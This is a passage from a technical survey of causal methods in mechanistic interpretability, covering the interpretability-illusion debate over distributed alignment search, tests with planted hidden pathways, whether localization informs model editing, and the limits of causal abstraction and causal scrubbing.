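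Grant and colleagues suggest moving the shifted vector to the nearest mixture of natural A vectors. In this example, doing so returns the sum to zero, which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused the effect. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the nearest mixture is the midpoint between the two natural A vectors. The network never produces that midpoint either, and doesn't classify it as A.

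A hidden pathway can also have an effect that appears only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, a third class, C, depends partly on a context value. The shifted input still counts as A when this value is 0.5, but it counts as C when the value is 0.9, even though no natural input counts as C at 0.9. An experiment that used only low context values would miss this side effect.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. The third unit is part of how the method works if the claim is only that adding a vector makes the network answer A, but it undermines the claim that the network normally recognises A this way.

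### Learning which subspace to swap

The risk is greater when an algorithm chooses the intervention. Networks often spread one variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several purposes, so patching individual neurons may not isolate the variable. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and others introduced in 2023, searches for a direction or a larger subspace that represents the variable.

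For a single direction, let $v$ be a vector of length 1, and let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be a component's activations on two inputs. To swap the value along $v$ from A into B, the researcher sets

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

This gives B the same value as A along $v$ and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged.

The researcher proposes a variable, such as which of two names comes first, and works out what the network should answer if that variable took its value from the other input. Gradient descent then adjusts $v$, with the network's weights frozen, until the swap produces those answers as often as possible. The final score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new input pairs on which the swap gives the predicted answer. This final test can be static even though the search for $v$ is adaptive.

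The training objective depends only on the network's answers, so any direction that produces the right answers satisfies it, including one that works through a hidden pathway.

### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described how this can happen. A swap along $v$ changes the answer only if the two inputs have different values along $v$ and changing that value affects the output. But $v$ can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. One is disconnected, meaning that the inputs differ along it but it has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, meaning that changes along it would affect the output but natural inputs hardly vary along it.

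In a two-dimensional example, the horizontal axis is the disconnected direction and the vertical axis is the dormant one. Two natural activations lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the output depends only on the vertical coordinate. If $v$ points diagonally, halfway between the two axes, then replacing the component of (1, 0) along $v$ with that of (−1, 0) gives (0, −1). The swap turns a horizontal difference into a vertical change, so the output responds to a vertical coordinate of −1, which neither input produced.

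They also give a network with three hidden units that copies its input $x$ to its output:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third does the copying. Patching the third unit from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. But patching along the diagonal between the first two units gives the hidden state (3, 2, 1), whose output is also $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, so we can't tell the two interventions apart from the output alone.

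MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space lie in the nullspace of its output matrix. To look for the illusion in MLP layers, Makelov and colleagues split a learned direction into a nullspace part and a rowspace part, of which only the rowspace part affects the layer's output. If the direction works only because the two are combined, patching along the rowspace part alone should have little effect.

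Makelov and colleagues tried this on the Mary-and-John task. The S-inhibition heads pass the names' positions to the name movers, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for the MLP layer in between. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in that layer, and another in the residual stream after it, for swapping the positions of the two names. The table shows what share of the logit difference each swap removed and how often the network then preferred the wrong name. Removing 100% would make the two names equally likely.

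| What they swapped | Logit difference removed | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Rowspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Nullspace part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Rowspace part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping activations along the learned MLP direction removed nearly half of the logit difference, although swapping the whole layer's activations slightly strengthened the right answer. The MLP direction lost most of its effect when its nullspace component was removed. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect in the equivalent test, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as a genuine representation of name position.

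The illusion may also explain why other researchers could replace a fact by making a small change to an MLP layer's weights, even where causal tracing suggested that the layer didn't store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping activations along one direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit, so the edit can also work by activating a dormant pathway.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

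In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations vary in whatever directions earlier layers produce, which can include directions in the nullspace of later layers. A faithful direction can therefore have a large nullspace component too.

They support this with the three-unit network, where the rowspace part of the third unit's direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). If this vector goes into the swap formula without being scaled to unit length, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. The direction that actually does the copying therefore loses four fifths of its effect and fails the test.

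That result depends on the vector's length. The swap formula requires a vector of length 1, but this one has a length of about 0.45. After rescaling, the patch gives 5, the full effect, although a footnote in the reply says that rescaling would make the failure worse. The illusory direction also passes the rescaled test. Only one combination of the three units affects the output, so both directions have the same rowspace part. The toy network therefore shows that the test can miss an illusory direction, but not that it rejects faithful ones.

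The toy network also supports a different objection. Its computation can be written as

$$y = x - x + x,$$

where the first two terms come from two diagonal directions in the plane of the first two units. On this description, the illusory direction holds a real copy of $x$ whose effect another copy normally cancels. Both descriptions fit every natural input. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network. In a transformer, however, they find it implausible that every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain such a cancelling pair.

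Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The interchange accuracy was only 4.2%, compared with the network's 91.6% accuracy on the task and the roughly 85% they had found with DAS in another model, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued for measuring the logit difference instead, because several components usually contribute to the same signal. A component that removes half of the difference rarely changes the answer alone, but three such components together would.

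I would put most weight on the whole-layer swap.

Replacing the layer's whole activation with one it produces on another prompt makes the right answer only slightly stronger. Whether the learned direction is dormant or normally cancelled, its effect doesn't occur when the layer is in a natural state. The swap along that direction is therefore good evidence that the direction can influence the answer, but poor evidence that the layer normally passes on the names' positions. Wu and colleagues are still right that a large nullspace component doesn't by itself discredit a direction.

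### Planting hidden pathways

The argument was hard to settle because nobody knew which interventions in a real model succeed for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by adding their own hidden pathways to four pretrained models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). The tasks were subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

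Each planted unit computes

$$a(x) = \text{ReLU}(u \cdot \tilde{x} - b),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the input to a later MLP layer, $u$ is a chosen direction, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Liu and Chen set the threshold $b$ slightly above the largest value of $u \cdot \tilde{x}$ on any test prompt. The unit therefore stays at zero on all of these prompts and the model's answers don't change, but an intervention that pushes the activation far enough along $u$ switches it on.

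They planted 24 units at a time, in four versions that differ in where the units send their output:

- New units write straight to the residual stream.
- The units drive one existing neuron.
- The units drive 64 existing neurons.
- The units drive 128 existing neurons, but each neuron stays within its natural range.

They then ran 1,405,500 interventions over 928 combinations of model, task, site and pathway. These included ordinary patches, mean-difference patches of various strengths, and several forms of DAS. For each successful intervention, they switched off the planted units and checked whether the answer flipped back. If it did, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

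### Distance from natural activations is a poor guide

An obvious way to find such cases is to measure how far the altered activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen tested two measures, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural activations (local PCA), which Grant and colleagues had used. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, which is 0.5 by chance.

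On the gender task, both measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. This is probably because a small change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often requires a larger one. Reversing the measures wouldn't make them reliable, because on subject-verb agreement the scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.62. Two other measures did better in some cases but were inconsistent. One of them, proposed by Grant and colleagues, adds the unnatural part of the altered activation to other natural activations and records how much the output changes. Its scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

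The same two distance measures are more useful when applied to all interventions, including failures. They scored 0.53 to 0.84 at identifying interventions in which the planted pathway supplied more than half of the decision, but they fail at the narrower task of identifying which successful interventions to trust.

### Clamping later neurons to their natural range

Liu and Chen propose testing the later computation instead. For each MLP neuron after the intervention site, they record its range in natural runs that give the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the intervention with every neuron clamped to its range. If $\text{LD}$ is the logit difference after the intervention and $\text{LD}_\Pi$ the logit difference with clamping, the hidden-pathway contribution is

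$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \text{sign}(\text{LD})\,(\text{LD} - \text{LD}_\Pi)\big)}{\text{median}\,|\text{LD}(x)|},$$

where the median is over natural prompts. Suppose an intervention gives a logit difference of 4, clamping reduces it to 1, and a typical natural difference is 3. The HPC is then $(4-1)/3 = 1$, so the intervention gained a whole typical margin from neurons outside their natural range. A change that lies entirely in a nullspace scores zero, because it doesn't alter any later neuron.

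With the first three kinds of pathway, clamping scored between 0.82 and 1.00 in every model and task. These pathways push at least one neuron outside its range by design, so Liu and Chen treat them as a basic check that the method works. The main test is the fourth kind, in which each neuron's value is ordinary but the combination is unusual, just as a height and a weight can each be common but rarely occur in the same person.

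For this harder case, they also tried projecting each layer's activations onto the surface through the 30 nearest natural activations before clamping. The table compares AUROC scores for pathways through 64 neurons with those for pathways that stay in range.

| Model and task | 64 neurons: local PCA | 64 neurons: clamping | In range: local PCA | In range: clamping | In range: projection and clamping |
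|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
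| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Projection helps in the three larger models, but it leaves the score at chance for Qwen2.5-7B on the gender task. None of the methods worked reliably in that setting, and only 6 of the 24 combinations had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score. Liu and Chen describe the in-range case as an open problem.

The scores are also not reliable to two decimal places. Repeating one GPT-2 experiment on a different graphics processor lowered the clamping score from 0.86 to 0.76 and the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66.

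### Optimisation finds the shortcuts

DAS relied heavily on the planted pathways when trained on a model that contained them. On the gender task, the first three kinds of pathway supplied most of the decision in 81–100% of its successes, depending on the model. On subject-verb agreement, where the model's own signal is strong, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

Liu and Chen then prevented DAS from using the direction it had found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions in which activations vary most. On the gender task, DAS still succeeded on 8–26% of examples with the first three kinds of pathway, and at least three quarters of those successes relied on the pathways. High interchange accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the network normally uses the subspace, at least when an easier route exists.

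One remedy is to penalise unnatural activations during training. Grant and colleagues compare each altered vector $\hat{h}$ with $h_{\text{CL}}$, the average of natural activations that have the variable values the swap was meant to produce. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac12\,\lVert \hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac12 \cos(\hat{h}, h_{\text{CL}}),$$

and they add it to the DAS objective with an adjustable weight. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without lowering the interchange accuracy.

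Grant and colleagues also tested a version that applies only to the subspaces DAS identifies, using a small classifier and artificial data. When this version replaced the ordinary objective, the earth mover's distance along the relevant dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned subspaces worked better on classes absent from training. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new classes. Those runs used three different objectives, though, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of divergence. Grant and colleagues also stress that smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and Liu and Chen's distance results support that caution.

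Liu and Chen applied their penalty to later layers instead. The penalty grows as the MLP activations in those layers move away from those in natural runs with the intended answer. In GPT-2 on the gender task, it lowered the success rate of DAS from 94–98% to 87–89% with the first three kinds of pathway. The share of successes that relied mainly on a planted pathway fell from nearly 100% to under 5%. So the model's own mechanism had been available to DAS, which had selected the planted pathway instead. The penalty didn't fix the problem in the restricted search, where 92–100% of the remaining successes still relied on planted pathways. Liu and Chen haven't tested it on larger models.

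### How often this happens in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what a test can detect, but not how common such pathways are. To measure that, Liu and Chen ran their clamping test on the original four models, adding the name task for three of them, and counted successes with an HPC above 1. Their share was at most 0.8% in every model and task for ordinary patching, mean-difference patching and DAS.

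Restricted DAS gave a similar result in Pythia-6.9B. When only the main direction of variation and the original DAS direction were excluded, none of its 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. The model's own signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions.

The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where 30–32% of the restricted search's successes on subject-verb agreement exceeded the threshold with one or four main directions excluded (49 of 154 and 47 of 155), as did 12–14% on the gender task. All of these cases came from interventions at the last word that pushed normally active neurons outside their range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because there is no planted pathway to switch off to confirm them. Clamping can also cause later layers to compensate, which makes the HPC less accurate.

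The low rates are good evidence that ordinary interventions on these tasks rarely depend on individual neurons outside their range, but almost no evidence about unusual combinations of in-range values. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes of the first three kinds, but at most 2.6% of the in-range kind. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last word, so it would miss a pathway through attention or at another position.

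### What cosine and norm checks rule out

Many studies use simpler checks. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B states its confidence in its answers. Steering, patching and mean ablation at the line break after the answer all affected the stated confidence, while the same interventions one token later had almost no effect. They concluded that the model evaluates its answer automatically and stores the result at the line break for later use.

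To check that its interventions hadn't simply pushed the model into an unnatural state, one study compared activations before and after each one. It measured the change in direction with cosine similarity and the change in length with the ratio of the vectors' norms. It then compared these figures with the natural variation between pairs of trials, using 3,000 trials.

For patching, mean ablation and mild steering, both figures were within the range that covers the middle 90% of natural pairs. The stronger steering had cosine similarities of 0.992 to 0.995, below the natural range's lower end of 0.997 to 0.998, although Kumaran and colleagues say that all their interventions were within the range. A cosine of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of 3.6 degrees and 0.992 to 7.3 degrees, about twice as large. The main finding doesn't depend on the stronger steering, since weaker steering also changed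 the stated confidence.

These checks can rule out a large displacement of the activation. The comparison with the next token also makes it unlikely that the size of the disturbance alone explains the change in stated confidence. At layer 25, for example, corruption moved the activations by similar amounts at the line break and the next token, but patching recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence at the line break and −1.4% at the next token.

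Neither check can rule out a hidden pathway. Natural activations at the line break are almost parallel, so confident and unconfident trials differ only in a small part of the vector. An unnatural change of the same size would give the same cosine and could leave the length unchanged. Liu and Chen didn't test cosine or length, but both measures describe only the altered activation, and more detailed measures of that kind failed in their experiments. The next token is also a limited control, because later layers may process the two positions differently.

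Kumaran and colleagues have better evidence from another experiment, in which they copied the whole activation at the line break from one trial into another. Activations from low-confidence trials lowered the stated confidence and those from high-confidence trials raised it, in both cases by more than swaps between trials with similar confidence did. The model had produced each copied vector at that position itself, so the swap avoids the main weakness of steering. The combination of the copied vector with the rest of the new prompt could still be unnatural, and a clamping test on the later layers could help check this.

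## From finding that a component matters to saying what it does

A researcher can keep every activation in its natural range, find that a component changes the output, and still not know what the component does. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) demonstrates this clearly by applying neuroscientists' methods to a computer chip, which engineers understand completely.

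### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. The simulation tracks 3,510 transistors accurately enough to run video games. They treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as three behaviours of one animal. They forced one transistor at a time to stay switched on, started each game, and checked whether the system drew the first frame.

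| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

Jonas and Kording call it grossly misleading to conclude that some of the 186 are "Donkey Kong transistors". Transistors make up logic gates, gates make up larger units such as adders, and an adder works the same way whichever game is running. Whether a fault in the adder stops a game depends on the instructions and numbers the chip processes before the first frame. Another game, or a later stage of the same one, would probably give a different set of transistors.

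The list also depends on the replacement value. Forcing a transistor on does damage only if the program requires it to be off at some point. Some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed unnecessary may be essential because they have to be on at certain moments. Similarly, a constant can replace an attention head that nearly always outputs that constant, even if the model depends on that output.

"Donkey Kong needs this transistor" is therefore true under the test, but it describes the program and the test as well as the transistor. A description of the transistor's function would be more like "this transistor helps carry the 1 from one column of an addition to the next", which has consequences for every program. To get closer to such descriptions, Jonas and Kording suggest either controlling the code so that the chip repeats a single operation while experimenters damage it, or starting from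 a theory, since someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one.

An attention head in a trained network does far more than a transistor in a processor, so heads might be more specialised. Jonas and Kording accept that damaging larger pieces, such as a whole graphics chip, could roughly separate functions. But they regard locating a function as only the first step towards understanding it.

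Hu and colleagues describe the same gap in networks as the difference between causal relevance and causal role. An ablation can establish relevance. To establish a role, they recommend stating the operation the component supposedly performs, then predicting where an intervention's effect should appear and which later quantities should and should not change. In the name circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads supposedly turn the name movers' attention away from "John". If so, ablating the S-inhibition heads should increase the name movers' attention to "John" and lower the logit difference, and it should have much less effect in sentences where no name repeats.

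### Where a fact is and where to edit it

If causal tracing revealed where a network stores a fact, that location should also be a good place to change the fact. Following this idea, Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to choose where to apply their editing method, ROME. ROME makes a small change to the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

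Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the idea one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact they traced the effect of restoring MLP layers in groups of five, then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers separately. If $p$ is the probability of the new answer, their main measure of success was

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}},$$

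so raising the probability from 0.02 to 0.90 scores about 0.90.

At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. At most layers it was close to zero. In a regression across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and the tracing effect explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%.

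These figures look more dramatic than they are, because nearly all the edits worked. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. The high scores can't be the whole explanation, though, because tracing also added little when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. There, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject's words, which is the task most like tracing.

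Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows which activations carry the fact during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer might override what several others contribute. On this reading, the tracing results can be correct without helping researchers choose a layer to edit.

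Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, attributed more of the problem to how tracing measures importance. Tracing scores components by their effect on the output, so it may favour those that extract the answer at the end over those that look up the fact. They confirmed that editing components chosen this way often worked no better than updating the whole model. They then searched directly for the lookup step in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes to read the sport from each layer and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. For other facts, they used path patching to find the MLP layers that feed the extraction components.

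Models edited only in the lookup layers were less likely to return to the old answer when asked a multiple-choice question. When Guo and colleagues retrained the models on half of the edited facts, the other half also came back more slowly or not at all. This is consistent with the earlier result, because the rewrite score measures only whether the model gives the new answer to the original prompt. Edits in many places can achieve that, but other parts of the network may still have access to the old fact. The evidence suggests that a component's role is a better guide than its importance to where an edit will last.

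Researchers also argue in the opposite direction, using a successful edit to infer where a behavior is located. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that this inference can fail badly. They repeated an earlier study that had used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model, and steered those heads to make its answers more truthful. Steering the selected heads worked much better than steering random sets of 16 ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), a well-controlled result that seems to show that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

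Wang and Veitch then replaced the steering vectors with edits trained to favour truthful answers. At the 16 selected heads, these edits worked about as well as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads, but they often worked just as well at the same random heads as before. Wang and Veitch also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Editing the single head was enough in 5 cases, and none of those 5 heads had a high probe score.

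The original control failed because the same statistics determined both which heads were selected and what the steering vectors were. A head whose activations separate true answers from false ones poorly also yields a noisy vector, so the random heads received worse interventions. The success of trained edits at random heads shows that a successful edit is little or no evidence that truthfulness has a particular location. It doesn't prove that truthfulness has none, because a trained edit may work through a hidden pathway. Wang and Veitch note that the selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the score depends on the probabilities of fixed answers and not on what the model writes.

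### Swapping a proposed variable

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) starts from a complete algorithm and uses interchange interventions to test it. This requires the researchers to say exactly what value a component should hold, which the earlier experiments did not. The paper's example is a network that adds three numbers, $x + y + z$. The hypothesis is that the network first computes an intermediate sum $S = x + y$, stores it at a location $L$, and later adds $z$.

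1. The researcher runs the network on a base input, say (1, 2, 3). The answer is 6.
2. The researcher runs it on a source input, say (7, 5, 4), and saves the activation at $L$. If the hypothesis is right, this activation represents $7 + 5 = 12$.
3. In the algorithm, setting $S$ to 12 while keeping $z = 3$ gives 15.
4. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) again with the saved activation at $L$. An output of 15 matches the algorithm.

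An ablation could show only that the answer changes, but here the size of the change also matters, because different contents at $L$ lead to different answers.

| What $L$ contributes to the answer | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 15 |
| $y + z$ | 10 |
| $x + z$ | 13 |
| $x$ alone | 12 |
| $x + y + z$ | 16 |
| Nothing | 6 |

The source has to be an input for which the rival algorithms predict different outputs. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with the source (4, 5, 6), for which their algorithm predicts 12. But each of these numbers is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so swapping in any two of them would give 12, and we can't tell from this pair of inputs which two numbers the network added.

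A real test uses many pairs. In symbols, its interchange intervention accuracy is

$$\text{IIA} = \Pr_{(b,s)}\big[\,N(b;\, L \leftarrow s) = A(b;\, S \leftarrow s)\,\big],$$

where $N$ is the network, $A$ is the algorithm, $b$ is the base and $s$ the source. When the base and the source are always the same input, this reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task.

Even a wrong hypothesis has an accuracy above zero. Suppose the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9 and $L$ really holds $y + z$. The $x + y$ hypothesis still predicts the right output when $x' - x = z' - z$, where primes mark values from the source, which happens on 6.7% of pairs. If $L$ holds the full total, the $x + y$ hypothesis is right when $z' = z$, which happens on 10% of pairs. An accuracy is therefore most informative when reported with the accuracies of rival hypotheses on the same pairs.

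If the network matches the algorithm for every pair, both for the intermediate sum and for the stored $z$, Geiger and colleagues call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. The algorithm is much simpler than the network, but every change to one of its variables has a counterpart in the network with the same result. A probe might also read $z$ at $L$, but if the swap transfers only $x + y$, later layers don't use that copy of $z$.

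Geiger and colleagues applied the method to models that classify whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not", and an algorithm could compute the right answer by comparing matching phrases and combining the results step by step. A model based on BERT, a 2018 language model, got 88% of the hardest test right, compared with 46% for an older type of network. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT-based model partly followed the algorithm's structure, but showed no sign of that structure in the older network.

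### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention changes something that should matter and checks that the output changes as predicted. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, instead replaces everything that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is true, all at once, and checks that the network still performs its task.

In the addition example, suppose the hypothesis is that $L$ holds $x + y$, another location $M$ holds $z$, and the rest of the network plays no part. To scrub a run on (1, 2, 3), the researcher makes three replacements.

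- The activation at $L$ comes from a random input with the same $x + y$, such as (3, 0, 8).
- The activation at $M$ comes from a random input with the same $z$, such as (7, 5, 3).
- All the other activations come from a random input, such as (9, 4, 6).

If the hypothesis is right, the network still answers 6. If instead $L$ carries only $x$, and a component that the hypothesis leaves out carries $y$, the scrubbed network adds 3, 4 and 3 and answers 10. For a hypothesis with several stages, the procedure works backwards from the output and also resamples the inputs to each stage. A single run testing a detailed hypothesis can therefore combine activations from dozens of different inputs.

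Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and never closes one that isn't open. Thus "(())" is balanced, and "())(" isn't, even though its counts are equal. The team's explanation had three parts:

1. Two heads check that the counts are equal and that the string starts with an opening parenthesis. A third head checks that the nesting depth never falls below zero. These three heads supply the important information for the output.
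2. The two counting heads read only the first position, where an earlier head has recorded the proportion of opening parentheses.
3. The depth head reads every position and depends on whether the depth there, counted from the right, is negative.

The score runs from 0%, for the loss the model gets when someone shuffles the labels, to 100%, for its normal loss of 0.0003.

| Parts of the explanation tested | Performance recovered |
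|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

Redwood Research judged the explanation reasonably accurate but incomplete. The percentages are generous, however. The 72% corresponds to a loss of 1.22, while a model that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced", the true frequency, would have a loss of only 0.573. A loss of 1.22 looks good on this scale because this model is extremely confident, so shuffling the labels gives it a loss of about 4.4. Because of the same confidence, each mistake the scrubbed model makes also adds a lot to its loss, so a loss of 1.22 doesn't mean that its answers are worse than guesses.

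The scores fall as the hypothesis becomes more specific, because each extra claim permits more replacements. A hypothesis that treats the whole computation as important permits none and recovers 100%. A recovery score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the hypothesis rules out. In a second study, of induction in a two-layer model, a simple hypothesis recovered 35% of performance and a revised one 86%. The revised hypothesis let information flow through more paths, so some of the gain came from its being less restrictive.

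A false hypothesis can also pass. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't show which one a component detects. Like a faithfulness score, the recovery score can be high for an account that omits components that work against the right answer. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary make a hypothesis more specific in whatever way most changes its score, which would expose such omissions.

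In a later review, a member of the team wrote that the main contribution had been negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research within months. Another commenter replied that explanations of tiny models, such as networks trained on modular arithmetic, had held up well.

### Many explanations can pass

Even a perfect score doesn't single out one explanation. A layer might store $x$, $y$ and $z$ in three separate parts, which later layers add. Swapping the first two parts together gives $x' + y' + z$, so the hypothesis that the layer contains the sum $x + y$ scores 100%. Swapping the last two gives $x + y' + z'$, so the hypothesis that it contains $y + z$ also scores 100%. Swapping all three gives the source's total. The layer passes every test for a sum, even though it hasn't added anything. These hypotheses also pass causal scrubbing, because replacing (1, 2) with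 (3, 0) leaves the sum unchanged.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers and compared several hypotheses about what each layer holds. The hypothesis that a learned subspace already held the full total scored perfectly in every layer. We would expect this even in layers where the numbers are still separate, provided the subspace contains all three. Swapping $x$ alone can help distinguish these cases. If the output becomes $x' + y + z$, where $x'$ is the swapped-in value, the layer still holds $x$ separately.

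Small networks make it possible to list the explanations systematically. Méloux and colleagues did this in 2025 for networks that compute simple logical functions, and found many explanations that passed. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe the result as showing that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. Even for a rule as simple as "exactly one of two inputs is on", a network could check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on, or it could check for each of the two acceptable cases and combine the answers.

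The problem gets worse as researchers allow more complicated alignment maps, which translate between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, researchers can use sufficiently flexible maps to align a network with any algorithm for its task.

Suppose every input produces a different activation at the chosen layer. The activation then identifies the input, so an unrestricted map can assign it any value the algorithm computes from that input, such as $x + y$, $x - y$ or how many of the three numbers are prime. After a swap, the map can turn the new combination of values into any activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The accuracy is then 100%, even if the network itself doesn't compute those values.

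The construction needs a network that gives the right answers on the inputs considered, a layer that gives each input a different activation, and at least one activation at that layer for every answer the algorithm might require. There must also be enough of these activations for each combination of values to have its own. Large, high-dimensional networks may come close to meeting these conditions. If a layer gives the same activation for two inputs with different values of the variable, no map can separate them and the hypothesis fails.

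One reply is to restrict the map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues define causal abstraction generally enough to permit complicated maps, but distributed alignment search learns only a rotation of the activation space, after which each variable must occupy its own set of coordinates. A rotation can't memorise a table of inputs. However, this restriction assumes something about the network, and the search would miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly. Testing the map on inputs it wasn't fitted to also helps, because a memorised table wouldn't be expected to work on them. A flexible map could still pass this test by learning to carry out the algorithm itself.

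Explanations that give the same answers can sometimes be told apart. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* argues that scrubbing can't separate hypotheses that are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same value on every input. A commenter points out that this limit applies to individual steps, not to whole algorithms. Quicksort and merge sort both produce a sorted list, but they pass through different intermediate states. If a hypothesis spelled out the steps of quicksort and the network used merge sort, scrubbing those steps would damage the network's performance. A detailed explanation is therefore easier to refute, and passing the test is stronger evidence for it.

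Some ambiguity would remain even then. The labels $x + y$ and $100 - x - y$ sort the inputs into the same groups, so scrubbing permits the same replacements under both. This doesn't matter if we only want to know which inputs the network treats alike, but it does if we want to use the label to predict what the network will do with inputs outside the data, because two descriptions that match on every tested input may differ on others.

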